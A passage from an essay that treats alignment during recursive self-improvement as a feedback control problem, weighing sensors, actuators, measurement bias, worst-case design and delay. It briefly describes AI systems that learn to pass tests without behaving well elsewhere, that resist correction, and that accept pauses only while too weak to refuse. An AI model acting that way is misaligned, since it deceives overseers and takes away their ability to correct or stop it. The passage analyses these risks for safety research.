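*Maintaining Alignment During RSI As A Feedback Control Problem* (2025), a blog post, applies control theory to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. It considers recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which an AI system repeatedly improves itself. Much alignment theory assumes that developers must give the system exactly the right values before this begins. The post compares that to sending a rocket to Mars by aiming it perfectly at launch. Over a straight line of 200 million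 kilometres, a rocket aimed a hundredth of a degree off would miss by about 35,000 kilometres, five times the diameter of Mars. Real rockets reach Mars because they correct their course on the way.

By analogy, developers would need sensors, such as behavioural tests and tools for inspecting a model's internal workings. They would also need actuators, such as further training, that reliably push the system in a known direction, even if imprecisely. According to the post, they also need a definition of the target and a way to measure the distance from it, and long delays can make a controllable system uncontrollable.

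A commenter objected that the last requirement is the whole difficulty, because people have only a vague idea of the set-point for an AI system and no reliable way to measure how far a system is from it. If they had a reliable measurement, the commenter added, they could train directly on it and wouldn't need control theory. The rocket analogy leaves out this difficulty, because the rocket's navigators know where Mars is. The equation at the start of this section supports the objection, because a biased measurement of alignment would act like the thermometer that reads 3 degrees too low.

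But a partial measurement can be useful. A test that reliably detects lying lets developers correct it, even if they can't say what a perfectly aligned system would do. The test doesn't protect against faults it doesn't detect.

Perrier goes further than the post and writes down a control problem. In his toy model, training changes a model's weights a little at each step, and a noisy score y, such as a measure of how toxic the output is, depends on those weights. The controller keeps y close to a target y* while limiting the changes. This is a linear quadratic regulator with a filter that estimates the weights from the score. But y* comes from a policy that someone has already set, and nothing in the toy model tests whether a low score means harmless output.

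He anticipates the objection that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. He replies that this objection applies to every optimisation method, and that control theory has tools for the worst case, such as minimax optimisation. These tools can help when the designer is unsure of the objective. In the small plant from the first section, suppose the designer knows only that ρ lies between 1 and 100. If the designer chooses the best gain for ρ = 1 and ρ is really 100, the objective is 4.4 times its minimum. The opposite mistake makes it 3.4 times its minimum. A gain of 0.24 keeps the objective within 1.54 times its minimum for any ρ in the range.

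That is a gain from formal methods, but the range must contain the true ρ, a requirement that assistance games share. The calculation also uses the plant model, so a model-free designer would have to find the compromise by experiment. Worst-case methods don't protect against a consideration that the designer left out of the range.

### Which objections depend on speed

The algae reactor described earlier is a good candidate for an outer loop. An operator who mistakenly maximises productivity makes no profit, sees this in the monthly accounts and connects a different signal. The objections that corrections arrive too late or that machines resist them have little force here, because the delay costs some money but leaves the algae alive, and the controller can't falsify the accounts. The operator still needs a limit on the dilution rate, because feedback can't bring back algae that have been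 washed out.

The objection about measurement applies to the reactor in full. If the accounts omit the damage that its waste does to a river, the operator won't find the mistake by studying them, however often or for however many years. The operator needs another source of information, such as a complaint from someone downstream. The same is true when an objective is missing from the prior or when people's wishes conflict. A slow process gives people time to notice these problems and look for another source, but it doesn't supply one.

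Wiener limited his warning to machines that act too fast and irrevocably for people to interfere. Byrnes's argument suggests that the warning also applies to slow processes if the machine can prevent the correction. A training run that lasts weeks leaves time for tests, but the tests are of little use if the system has learned to pass them without behaving well elsewhere. Silver and Sutton suggest that the physical world will slow agents down, because a drug trial takes months however clever the agent that designed the drug. This is true only where agents must wait for physical results, and an agent that writes software can often test its work in seconds.

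The post on self-improvement proposes pausing the system after each round of improvement for as long as the tests take, which directly addresses the problem of delay. The post adds that a system that is at least mostly aligned should accept being paused. That may be true, but the pause is most needed when the system is not mostly aligned. A second commenter wrote that pessimists expect the first system to have the wrong goals already and to accept correction only while it is too weak to refuse. Their fear is not that small deviations will grow from one round to the next. In the case they describe, a pause works only if the developers can impose it without the system's cooperation.
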